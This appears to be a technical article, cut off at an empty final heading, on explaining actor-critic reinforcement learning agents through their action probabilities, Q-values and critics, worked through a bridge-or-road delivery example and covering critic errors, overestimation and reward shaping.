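# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents through their policies and Q-functions

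## The actor, the critic and what each leaves to inspect

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses neural networks to choose its actions. Such agents can play Atari games from raw pixels and control simulated robots, but a person can't tell why an agent turned left by looking at its weights.

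*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by whether they try to explain a particular action, a sequence of interactions, or the agent's whole policy. Actor-critic agents are of special interest here because they contain two networks to inspect. The actor picks the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. An explanation can draw on either network, and it can go wrong by crediting one with what the other did.

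### The basic quantities

A policy, written π, maps each state to a single action if it is deterministic, or to a probability for each action, π(a|s), if it is stochastic. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 10 to the return if it arrives now, 9 after one step and 8.1 after two.

Everything the critic might estimate is an expected return of some sort:

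- The state value, V(s), is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy.
- The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.
- The advantage, A(s,a), is Q(s,a) − V(s): how much better the action is than the policy's average.

All of these are defined for a particular policy. If the agent is going to behave differently next week, its Q-values today change too, because they include the expected rewards from next week's behaviour.

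The Bellman equation follows from splitting the return in two. There is the reward on the next step, r, and there is everything after it, which is simply the return from the next state, s′, with one extra factor of γ. Taking expectations gives, for a fixed policy:

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Each value depends only on the values at the next step, so in a small problem one can start at the end and work backwards. A Bellman backup uses this dependence to update a value estimate, moving it towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

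### A delivery at a junction

A vehicle at a junction can deliver a parcel by bridge or by road. Each step uses fuel, which gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The bridge takes one step, after which the vehicle either delivers the parcel (+10, with probability 0.8) or falls (−10, with probability 0.2). The road takes three steps and always ends in a delivery, with the +10 arriving on the third step. The episode ends after a delivery or a fall, so the value beyond that point is 0.

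The backups run from the customer's door to the junction:

- Last stretch of the road: −1 + 10 = 9
- Middle stretch of the road: −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1
- Choosing the road at the junction: −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39
- Choosing the bridge at the junction: −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 5

So Q(road) = 5.39 and Q(bridge) = 5. If the current policy takes the road with probability 0.6, then V at the junction is 0.6 × 5.39 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.234, and the advantages are +0.156 for the road and −0.234 for the bridge. These sum to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities, as advantages always do.

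The road's lead of 0.39 depends on the discount factor, γ. With no discounting, the road would be worth 7 and the bridge 5. At γ = 0.85, the road would be worth about 4.65, so the bridge would be the better choice. The two tie at γ ≈ 0.874. Someone chose γ before training began, and any explanation of the road decision that uses Q-values depends on that choice.

### One training step for each network

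A learning algorithm usually has no access to the 0.8 and the 0.2. It sees trips. After each step it can compute the temporal-difference error, or TD error, which compares what the critic estimated before the step with what the step and the next estimate now suggest:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic's values are correct and the vehicle takes the road. Then the TD error is δ = −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 − 5.234 = 0.156, exactly the road's advantage. The TD error varies much more on the bridge, where a safe crossing gives 9 − 5.234 = 3.766 and a fall gives −11 − 5.234 = −16.234. Neither is close to the bridge's advantage of −0.234, but their average, weighted by the four-to-one odds of a safe crossing, is −0.234. *SPOTting the Future* (2026), a paper on explaining such agents, can therefore treat the TD error as an estimate of the advantage. The estimate is right on average when V is right, though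 a single TD error may be far off.

The critic learns by reducing the squared TD error, moving its estimate V(s) towards the target r + γV(s′), which is held fixed during the update. If the critic were a table with a step size of 0.1, its value for the junction would rise from 5.234 to about 5.61 after a safe crossing, or drop to about 3.61 after a fall.

The actor needs something else, a direction in which to change its weights θ so that the expected return goes up. Start from V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) and differentiate with the product rule:

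∇V(s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) + Σₐ π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a)

Rewards and transitions do not depend on θ, so by the Bellman equation ∇Q(s,a) is just γ times the expected ∇V(s′). The last term is therefore the original problem again, one step later. Unrolling it leaves one copy of Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) for every state the agent passes through. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, each copy is an average over the policy's own actions, which an agent can estimate simply by acting. It is also harmless to subtract V(s) from Q(s,a): the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0 and the subtracted part vanishes on average. The result is the policy gradient weighted by advantage, where J is the expected return from the start:

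∇J = E[ ∇log π(a|s) · A(s,a) ]

(Strictly, a state reached after t steps should also carry a factor of γ to the power t. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, ignore that factor and remark that policy-gradient implementations commonly do.)

The update makes an action more likely if it did better than the policy's average and less likely if it did worse. Subtracting V makes the estimate far less noisy, which is the usual reason for having a critic. At the junction, a single number z, the log-odds of taking the road, stands in for all the actor's weights. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to z = 0.405. Increasing z raises log π(road) at a rate of 0.4 and lowers log π(bridge) at a rate of 0.6. With a step size of 0.1 and the TD error in place of the advantage, one trip by road raises the probability of the road from 0.6 to only 0.6015.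 Starting from the same 0.6, a safe crossing of the bridge lowers it to 0.545, and a fall raises it to 0.80.

So a lucky crossing makes the policy slightly worse, but the method still works because the average update improves it. Over many trips, the average gradient on z is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.156 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.234 = 0.0936, which is positive and equals the gradient found by differentiating V at the junction directly.

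### A2C, A3C and PPO: a critic that estimates V

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C. Many copies of the agent run in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and all update the same weights. A2C is the synchronous version. Both follow the recipe just given, but they add up several steps of observed reward before using the critic's estimate.

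At the junction, a three-step return brings the estimate for choosing the road to 5.39 after one trip, while one-step backups take three trips. If every estimate starts at 0 and each one-step backup completely replaces the old estimate, the estimate for choosing the road is −1 after the first trip, −1.9 after the second and 5.39 after the third, because the +10 moves back by one state per trip.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Its advantage estimate blends the short and long versions by summing δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ and so on along the trajectory, where λ sets how much the later TD errors count. PPO goes over each batch of experience several times, and without some limit the policy can move far away from the one that collected the data. The algorithm therefore clips the ratio of an action's new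 probability to its old one. At a typical setting, this removes any gain from pushing the ratio above 1.2 when the advantage is positive, or below 0.8 when it is negative. If the old policy took the road with probability 0.6, a positive advantage gives no further gain from raising that probability above 0.72. Clipping made a large difference on seven simulated robotics tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues report an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

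Anyone inspecting an actor and a critic needs to check whether they are separate networks. In A3C, Mnih and colleagues typically used one network with two outputs, one for the action probabilities and one for V, which shared all the layers below. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks for the policy and value function in their robotics tests. The particle-physics paper *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* (2026) explains that when the networks are separate, the critic's loss contributes nothing directly to the actor's gradient, and the critic affects the actor only through the baseline in the advantage. When layers are shared, errors in predicting value also change the features the actor uses to choose actions, so a pattern found in those layers may have been learned for either output.

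### DDPG, TD3 and SAC: a critic that estimates Q

Steering angles and motor torques are continuous, and an algorithm cannot list every possible torque and compare their Q-values. Lillicrap and colleagues' answer was deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG, whose actor outputs a single action and learns from the slope of the critic. One training step goes like this:

1. The actor outputs an action, the algorithm adds noise to it for the sake of exploration, and the resulting transition (s, a, r, s′) goes into a replay buffer, a large store of past experience.
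2. The algorithm draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer. For each it computes a target, y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), using slow-moving copies of both networks (the target networks) so that the target does not shift with every update.
3. The critic takes a gradient step to reduce (y − Q(s,a))².
4. The actor takes a gradient step to increase Q(s, π(s)). By the chain rule, the gradient is the slope of Q with respect to the action times the slope of the action with respect to the actor's weights.
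5. The slow copies move a small fraction of the way towards the current networks.

Suppose the action is a speed, Q rises by 0.3 for each extra km/h, and raising one of the actor's weights by a unit adds 2 km/h. The gradient for that weight is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Rewards don't appear in this calculation because they train the critic, whose slope trains the actor. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) models a one-step version as a game in which the actor's payoff is the reward the critic predicts and the critic's payoff is its prediction loss. Neither the actor nor the critic maximises the true reward, but together they still seem to pursue it. The critic therefore matters more when explaining a DDPG agent than a PPO agent, since in PPO observed rewards enter the actor's update directly. A DDPG actor learns from the critic's slope even where that slope is wrong.

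*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) modified DDPG into TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) because a single critic tends to overestimate Q-values. TD3 trains two critics, uses the smaller of their estimates in the target, and updates the actor less often than the critics. A TD3 agent therefore has two Q-values to inspect for each action, but the actor is updated directly from the gradient of only one critic.

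Soft actor-critic (SAC) returns to a stochastic actor. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. A temperature α sets the size of the bonus. The actor's target is a distribution in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), so better actions are likelier but the others can still be chosen. The original method handles continuous actions; *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (2019) adapts it to discrete choices such as road or bridge.

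The entropy bonus changes how to interpret SAC's action probabilities and values. At the junction, a temperature of about 0.96 gives the road and the bridge odds of three to two. A fully trained SAC agent would therefore still take the bridge four times in ten, because its objective favours varied actions. Its V at the junction would be about 5.88 instead of 5.234, since SAC's V includes the entropy bonus as well as the reward. The Q-values stay at 5.39 and 5 only because no choices remain after the junction. In a longer task, they would also include bonuses from later choices.

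### What remains once training ends

A trained actor-critic agent needs only the actor to act. DDPG trains with four networks (actor, critic and a slow copy of each) but runs with only the actor. An A3C agent needs the shared layers and the output for action probabilities, but not the output for V. *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) describes discarding the critic as standard but wasteful, and proposes a search that uses both networks while the agent runs. Other agents have no policy without the critic. A deep Q-network agent has no separate actor and picks whichever action has the highest Q-value. *Actor-Critic without Actor* (2025) removes the actor for continuous control too and generates actions from the critic's gradients, partly because an ordinary actor always lags a little behind the critic it follows.

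If a company ships only the actor, an outside analyst who wants Q-values has to train a new critic on the frozen policy's behaviour. That critic may estimate the policy's expected returns very well, but it wasn't used to train the policy. With PPO, Q-values can be hard to get even when every network is available, because the critic usually gives V and not Q. At the junction, an analyst can recover Q(road) and Q(bridge) from the V-values of 7.1 and 0 only by also knowing the rewards, where each route leads and how often the bridge fails. Without a simulator or many recorded trips, the analyst can't read directly from a PPO agent how good the bridge would have been.

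### What an explanation can be built on

A policy is interpretable by design when its form lets a person follow each decision, as with a short set of rules or a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and leaves the opaque policy unchanged. Saulières draws roughly the same distinction. The two can look alike, as when an analyst trains a small, readable tree to imitate a neural network. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, point out that explaining the tree explains only an approximation of the network. They also caution against post-hoc rationalisations that are plausible but not valid, since these can create undeserved trust in the agent.

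Such rationalisations lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation is true of the agent, whether or not people find it convincing. The explanation "the vehicle took the road because the road's Q-value is 0.39 higher" has a mechanism behind it in a discrete SAC agent with an accurate critic, because training pulled the action probabilities towards those Q-values. A PPO agent may also choose the road with probability 0.6, but no part of it ever computed a Q-value, and the 0.39 comes from the analyst's own arithmetic. The explanation is then doubtful as an account of the agent, even though the Q-values it cites are correct for the junction.

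The table lists the raw material for post-hoc explanation but does not cover how far each reading of it can mislead. Anyone who has the weights can compute gradients, whichever algorithm trained the agent. Stored experience is useful because some methods trace an estimate back to its data. Milani and colleagues describe one that looks for the training transitions whose removal would change the Q-estimates most.

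| What to inspect | Which algorithms provide it | Question it could help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | A2C, A3C, PPO and SAC (for continuous actions, usually a mean and a spread). DDPG and TD3 output a single action. | How strongly does the policy favour this action here? |
| V | A2C, A3C and PPO directly. In DDPG and TD3, Q at the actor's own action; in SAC, an average of Q plus the entropy bonus. | How much return does the critic predict from this state? |
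| Q | DDPG, TD3 (two estimates) and SAC (with entropy bonuses). Usually absent from A2C, A3C and PPO. | Why this action and not that one? |
| Advantage | A2C, A3C and PPO estimate it from sampled steps during training. With a Q critic, subtract V from Q. | How much does this action gain or lose against the policy's average? |
| TD error | All six, if the critic survives and someone has recorded the reward and the next state. | Did this step turn out better or worse than the critic had estimated? |
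| Gradients | All six, with access to the weights. DDPG, TD3 and SAC also give the slope of Q with respect to a continuous action. | Which small changes to the input, or to the action, would move the output most? |
| Hidden layers | All six. Actor and critic often share them in A3C; SAC keeps them separate. | What information about the state does the network carry internally? |
| Stored experience | DDPG, TD3 and SAC, in the replay buffer. For A2C, A3C and PPO, only if someone kept a log. | Which past transitions shaped this estimate, and what did the agent never try? |

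## What action probabilities and Q-values do and do not say

Real critics make errors, but many bad explanations would still be bad if the critic were perfect. The following example therefore assumes that every value the critic outputs equals the true expected return. At the junction, the critic's value is 5.39 for the road and 5 for the bridge, and the vehicle takes the road. How much these values explain the choice depends on the algorithm and on what "explain" means.

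### What the critic does when the agent acts

A Q-learning agent uses its Q-values to choose actions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied such an agent in a small strategy game. Its networks estimated a Q-value for each possible attack, and the agent made the attack with the highest one. Raising another attack's value above it would have changed the agent's next move.

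The same experiment has no effect on an ordinary actor-critic agent once training is over. Changing the bridge's value from 5 to 50 does not change how often the vehicle takes the road, because only the actor is running. The critic affected the agent's behavior earlier, by helping to set the actor's weights during training.

### "Because its Q-value was highest"

People still explain actor-critic agents by saying that the agent chose an action because its Q-value was highest. Applied to the junction, the sentence needs five premises:

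1. The road had the highest Q-value of the available actions.
2. The difference between the Q-values affected the actor's training.
3. It did so at this junction. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so the actor may favour the road here because of updates it received at other junctions that look similar.
4. The effect lasted until the end of training.
5. If the bridge had had the higher Q-value, the agent would have favoured the bridge.

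If the critic is exact, the first premise is arithmetic. The fifth premise could mean that a different Q-value now would produce a different action now, which is true of Q-learning but false of an ordinary actor-critic agent. It could also mean that the agent would have learned to take the bridge if the bridge had been worth more throughout training, which may well be true of both.

The sentence is easiest to defend on the second reading. A bus leaves at 8.10 because a planner once worked out that 8.10 suits the most commuters, even though the driver only looks at the timetable. Similarly, the road's higher Q-value can be the reason the actor learned to choose the road. But this defence supports only a claim about how the actor came to behave as it does. It doesn't support the claim that "the agent compared the two routes and preferred the road", because no such comparison happened at the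 junction.

The defence works best for discrete SAC, where the critic's Q-values for both actions enter the actor's update directly, but it needs amending for DDPG and TD3. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (Balduzzi and Ghifary, 2015) sets out what a critic must get right to train a deterministic actor. The accuracy requirement concerns the slope of Q at the actor's own action, not the height of Q. Suppose Q has one peak at 30 km/h and a higher one at 70. An actor that starts at 40, where Q rises towards 30, will settle at 30. Training can be relied on only to find an action with a higher Q-value than nearby actions, as 30 km/h has here.

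PPO's critic estimates V and never rates the bridge, so it is false to say that the agent favours the road "because the critic rated the road higher". *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) warns that the link between the critic's expectations and the policy's decisions is weaker when a method trains the policy on the returns it actually collects. But "the agent favours the road because the road has the higher expected return" is defensible for PPO too, as a claim about the environment it learned in. The average gradient at the junction, 0.0936, is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.39, where 0.39 is the gap in expected return between the road and the bridge. No network computed that gap, but it shaped the policy through thousands of trips on which the road's return was slightly higher on average.

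Under a stochastic policy, an agent that takes the road with probability 0.6 takes the action with the lower Q-value on about four trips in ten. The Q-values can explain why the probability is 0.6, but only a random draw determines which action the agent takes on a given trip.

### A probability is not a degree of confidence

In SAC, π(road) = 0.6 reflects the difference in Q-values and the temperature α, which *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as the setting that trades exploration against performance. It does not mean "60% sure that the road is better". With an exact critic, the road is better by 0.39, and there is no uncertainty about that.

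With two actions, making the probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α) gives

π(road) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.39/α))

At α = 1 this is about 0.60, and at α = 0.1 it is about 0.98, although the critic, the routes and the gap are the same. Changing the units of the reward has a similar effect. If a programmer converts the rewards from euros to cents, the gap becomes 39, and at α = 1 the agent almost never takes the bridge. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning does not have this problem, because its optimal policy is the same at any scale of reward.

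They addressed this by tuning the temperature automatically until the policy's entropy, averaged over the states it visits, meets a target. This helps training, but it makes a single probability harder to interpret, because the probability in one state now depends on the others. If the target is an average entropy of 0.5, using natural logarithms, and the agent only ever faces our junction, the temperature settles at about 0.28 and the agent takes the road with probability 0.80. If the agent faces a second junction equally often, where the better route leads by 3.9, the policy has less entropy there, so the temperature has to rise to about 1.7 to keep the average at 0.5. The probability of taking the road at the first junction then falls to 0.56, even though that junction hasn't changed.

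PPO has no such formula, and its probabilities partly reflect how long training lasted. With a step size of 0.1 and no entropy bonus, average updates raise an action's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 after about 300 updates and to 0.99 after about 2,700, even though the gap in Q-values stays at 0.39 throughout.

Within a single fully trained discrete SAC agent, a more extreme action probability does indicate a larger gap in Q. Haarnoja and colleagues let entropy vary between states so that the policy can be random where the best action is uncertain and decisive where one action is clearly better. Multiplying the temperature by the log-odds gives the size of the gap, here 0.96 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.39. An analyst who has the actor and the temperature but has lost the critic can therefore still work out how much better the critic rated the road, but can't tell from the probability whether that preference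 rests on ten trips or ten million.

### One TD error is not an advantage

The bridge's advantage is −0.234, so choosing it is a slightly poor decision whether or not the agent falls. Its TD error, however, is +3.766 after a safe crossing and −16.234 after a fall. Anyone who judges the agent's decisions by the TD errors in a trip log will therefore rate the same choice as good four times out of five and as very bad the fifth time.

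Averaging over many trips would correct this, but slowly. The return from the bridge has a standard deviation of 8, so even with perfect state values, it would take about 4,700 crossings for the average TD error to lie two standard errors below zero. It is fair to describe a fall as a step that turned out much worse than expected, but the log of one trip isn't enough to establish that crossing was a mistake.

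In SAC, V includes an entropy bonus for the current choice that the Q-values lack. V at the junction is about 5.88, so subtracting it from Q gives −0.49 for the road and −0.88 for the bridge, which makes both actions seem worse than average. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, avoid this by subtracting the policy's average Q-value instead, which here gives +0.156 and −0.234, as before.

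They also trained critics to output advantages directly and compared them with other designs across fourteen tasks and roughly 27,000 training runs. The advantage critics did not improve return or robustness. They conclude that a designer can choose between Q-values and advantages on other grounds, and ease of explanation could be one of them. But an output labelled "advantage" needs checking. One of their designs learned an advantage and a state value that together made up Q, and in its best-performing version nothing fixed how Q was divided between the two. Differences between actions are still meaningful in such a network, but a positive "advantage" on its own may mean nothing.

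### What the level of a Q-value depends on

Kleuker and colleagues note that raising or lowering all the Q-values in a state by the same amount leaves the policy gradient of SAC's actor unchanged. The level of a Q-value is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, and designers often change it.

One way they do so is potential-based shaping. The designer picks a potential Φ(s), a score for how promising each state looks, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward on every step, so that the agent gets feedback before it reaches the goal. Over a whole episode, the additions nearly all cancel. The first step contributes −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁), the second contributes −γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. If the potential is zero once the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same holds starting from any state s, so every Q-value in that state falls by Φ(s) and the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

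Suppose the designer gives the junction a potential of 6, the middle stretch of the road 7 and the last stretch 9. The road's rewards become −0.7, 0.1 and 0, with a discounted sum of −0.61, and the bridge's value becomes −1. The agent still expects to deliver the parcel, but someone who saw only these values might report that it expects to lose whichever way it goes.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves it. Adding any other reward may change which policy is best, unless one assumes more about the environment. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. Given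 the same experience, the two make identical updates. They also have the same probabilities for their next action if their policies depend only on differences between Q-values, as nearly all policies in use do. Their Q-values always differ by Φ(s), but an observer could not tell from their behavior which agent had which Q-values.

Adding a constant to every reward can change an agent's behaviour if the task ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding c is the same as using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). In a task that never ends, every Q-value rises by c/(1 − γ), which is 10 when c = 1 and γ = 0.9, and behaviour is unaffected. But a delivery ends, and the potential must be zero at that point, which a constant potential isn't. The longer route also collects the constant more often. If every step's reward is one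 point lower, the Q-value at the junction drops to 2.68 for the road but only to 4 for the bridge.

| Change at the junction | Q(road) | Q(bridge) | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.39 | 5 | Road |
| Shaping with Φ(junction) = 6 | −0.61 | −1 | Road |
| All rewards × 10 | 53.9 | 50 | Road |
| 1 subtracted from every step's reward | 2.68 | 4 | Bridge |
| Each step's reward clipped to between −1 and 1 | −1.09 | 0.6 | Bridge |
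| SAC at α = 0.96, with a choice of two identical lanes on the road | 5.99 | 5 | Road |

Reward clipping distorts explanations the most. Some training code cuts off large rewards to keep updates stable, and at the junction this makes a delivery worth 1 and a fall worth −1. The fuel penalty stays at −1, so each step of driving now carries the same penalty as a fall. The critic's Q-values would be perfectly accurate for the clipped rewards, but an explanation based on them would describe a different task from the one the agent was meant to solve.

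Normalisation is milder if it only divides rewards by a measure of their spread, since that only changes the units. But if the code updates this measure during training, the units change along the way, and a Q-value of 0.5 early on may not represent the same amount of reward as a Q-value of 0.5 at the end. Subtracting the average reward, by contrast, shifts every reward by a constant and can reorder the routes as above.

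The last row of the table shows the effect of the entropy bonus when the middle stretch of the road is split into two lanes that lead to the same place with the same reward. A SAC agent earns a bonus for choosing between the lanes at random, and at the junction that bonus is worth 0.96 × ln 2 × 0.9, or about 0.60. It raises the road's lead from 0.39 to 0.99 and its probability from 0.60 to 0.74. An explanation that attributed the whole lead to safer delivery would be mostly wrong. To show how large the bonus is, MacGlashan and colleagues have the critic learn it as a separate component of the value.

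Even with the rewards unchanged, the bridge's Q-value of 5 is an average of crossings that each return 9 or −11. A bridge that returned 5 every time would have the same Q-value, and a critic of the kind described here could not distinguish the two. Discounting also makes delay hard to distinguish from possible failure. With γ = 0.9, a certain reward of 10 that is 22 steps away adds about 1 to the Q-value, as does a one-in-ten chance of getting it immediately.

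### Why not the bridge?

Answering a contrastive question such as "Why the road rather than the bridge?" in terms of return requires a value for each route. A critic that estimates only V gives the average of these values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. At the junction that average is 5.234, which is consistent with a road worth 5.39 and a bridge worth 5, but also with a road worth 5 and a bridge worth 5.585. V and the policy's probabilities together therefore don't determine which route is better.

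Information about the environment is missing, namely how often the bridge fails and what reward each outcome gives. The advantages that PPO estimates during training do not supply this information, because they exist only for the actions the agent took.

A simulator can supply the missing outcomes if someone can reset it to the junction. The analyst makes the vehicle take the bridge, records what happens, and repeats. A thousand simulated crossings would give an estimate of the bridge's value with a standard error of about 0.25, which is still large compared with the 0.39 difference between the road and the bridge. The alternative is to learn a model of the environment from recorded trips, but the model's errors become errors in the explanation. The bridge is worth 9 − 20p, where p is the chance of a fall. If the model puts p at 0.18 instead of 0.20, the bridge comes out at 5.40, just ahead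 of the road, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the agent made a mistake.

A critic that estimates Q avoids these problems, and MacGlashan and colleagues used Q-functions because they allow deeper inspection than state values. But Q(s,b) is the expected return from taking action b once in state s and then behaving as usual, which is narrower than what most people have in mind when they ask "why not b?"

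Suppose the agent has a third option at the junction. It can drive to a pier, for a reward of −1, and then take a ferry that delivers the parcel on the next step, for a reward of −1 + 10 = 9. This plan is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, more than either of the other routes. But suppose also that the current policy never goes to the pier and, if placed there, would always drive straight back to the junction. Then the exact Q-value of driving to the pier is −1 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9 × 5.234), or about 2.34. "The agent avoids the pier because going there is worth only 2.34" is true for this agent, given what it would do next, but it is no reason to think that the ferry is a bad idea. Judging the ferry fairly would require the value of the best policy after the deviation, which the critic of a fixed policy doesn't provide.

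Q-values can be accurate for the policy an agent followed during training but wrong for the one people see afterwards. Anderson and colleagues noticed that their agent's Q-values included large penalties for harming friendly units, even for attacks on enemies. Yet the trained agent seemed never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. The researchers traced the penalties to the training method, which estimated the value of a policy that sometimes moved at random to explore, and a random move could hit a friendly unit. The agent stopped exploring when training ended, but the penalties remained in its Q-values.

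## Whether the critic is accurate and agrees with the actor

A trained critic makes errors, so its values need three checks before anyone uses them as evidence about the actor. The critic is accurate if its predictions match the returns the agent actually gets. It ranks actions correctly if the action with the higher Q-value leads to more return. It agrees with the actor if the actor favours the actions the critic rates highest. A critic can pass any one of these checks and fail the other two.

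### How small an error reverses an explanation

The true Q-values at the junction are 5.39 for the road and 5 for the bridge. A critic that outputs 2.39 and 2 is too low by 3 on both routes, but it still correctly shows that the road is better by 0.39. A critic that outputs 5.19 and 5.20 is more accurate by any ordinary measure, since it is off by only about 4% on each route, but anyone who uses it to explain why the vehicle avoided the bridge will find the bridge rated higher than the road.

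Suppose the errors on the two routes are independent and normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 0.2, they reverse the order of the routes about 8% of the time. This rises to 29% with a standard deviation of 0.5, and to 46% with 2.5, which is half the size of the values. Errors that both routes share don't affect the order, because they cancel in the difference.

So the error has to be small compared with the differences between actions in the same state. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a method for learning from recorded data, similarly rescales Q-values by subtracting each state's average and dividing by the typical standard deviation within a state. The standard deviation at the junction is 0.195, half the gap between the routes, so errors of 0.2 in opposite directions can reverse their order.

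Calculating Q-values from a PPO critic is no more reliable. The road's Q-value is −1 + 0.9 × V(middle stretch), and the true V there is 7.1. If the critic estimates it at 6.67, about 6% too low, the road's Q-value is no longer higher than the alternative's.

### How accurate value networks are

Published measurements suggest that errors of 6% would be unusually good. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested the value networks of agents trained to control simulated robots with PPO and with TRPO, an older relative of PPO. Even for state-action pairs held out from training, the networks did well at predicting the target used in training, which is the network's previous estimate plus an estimated advantage. But their predictions of the return the agent went on to collect were off by about 50% for held-out pairs.

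For the pairs used in training, the error against returns was small too. Returns vary between episodes under a stochastic policy, so even a perfect critic would not match each one exactly. But the difference between the training pairs and the held-out pairs points to overfitting. A critic can therefore look accurate on the episodes it was trained on and be far off on new ones.

The agents still learned, because a critic that predicts poorly can still be a useful baseline. Ilyas and colleagues repeatedly estimated the policy gradient from the same policy and measured how well the estimates agreed. They compared three cases: the value network as the baseline, no baseline, and a near-exact value function fitted to five million state-action pairs. The near-exact function reduced the noise much more than the value network did, and at the usual sample size the value network seemed only slightly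 better than no baseline. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost an order of magnitude less reward than agents trained with the value network.

In the junction example, a critic can reduce noise in the actor's updates even when its predictions are poor. If the actor learns from whole returns with no baseline, the gradient on z, the log-odds of taking the road, has a variance of 15.6 from trip to trip. Subtracting the exact value of 5.234 reduces the variance to 9.2, and subtracting half that value reduces it to 10.8. The average gradient is 0.0936 in all three cases. A critic that is 50% too low therefore achieves three quarters of the noise reduction that the exact value gives, so an agent's good performance is little evidence that its critic predicts well. If the actor learns from shorter returns, the critic's estimate of a later state also enters the actor's update, and errors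 in that estimate can bias the update.

### Why critics overestimate

Errors in Q-values don't average out when training favours actions whose errors are positive. Suppose the critic's error on each route is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two estimates is 5.79 on average, which is 0.40 more than the road is worth. A Bellman backup that uses this maximum passes the discounted excess on to the preceding state.

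DDPG's actor follows the critic's gradient, so it also moves towards actions with inflated values, even though it never compares all the actions. In the TD3 paper, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this causes overestimation under some basic assumptions. They also measured it in DDPG agents learning to control two simulated walking robots. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy.

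These errors are a problem for explanation because they tend to favour whatever the agent does. In one case out of four in the example above, the critic values the bridge at 6 and the road at 4.39. An actor that learns from those values takes the bridge, and an analyst who consults them will report that the bridge is better by 1.61, when it is actually worse by 0.39.

TD3 counters this by using the smaller of two critics' estimates in the training target. In the example, if one critic chooses the route and the smaller of two independent estimates sets its value, the average is 5.04, which is 0.35 too low. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted the risk of underestimation because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so underestimates spread less during training. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites several experiments that found underestimation.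 The method is still used, for instance in the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on TD3.

Taking the minimum also lowers the target when the two critics disagree. If their estimates for the bridge are 4 and 6, the target uses 4, even if 5 is correct. A low Q-value in a TD3 agent may therefore reflect a difference between the critics' estimates for the next step rather than a low return. TD3 also adds noise to the action in the target, so its critics estimate values for a slightly noisier agent than the one that runs after training.

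Much of the overestimation comes from training the actor and critic at the same time. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the critic's estimates converged when the policy was fixed, whether the target network moved quickly or slowly, but diverged with a fast-moving target network when the policy was learning from those estimates. Fitting a new critic to a frozen actor should therefore avoid the worst of the overestimation.

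### Why a low Bellman error is not enough

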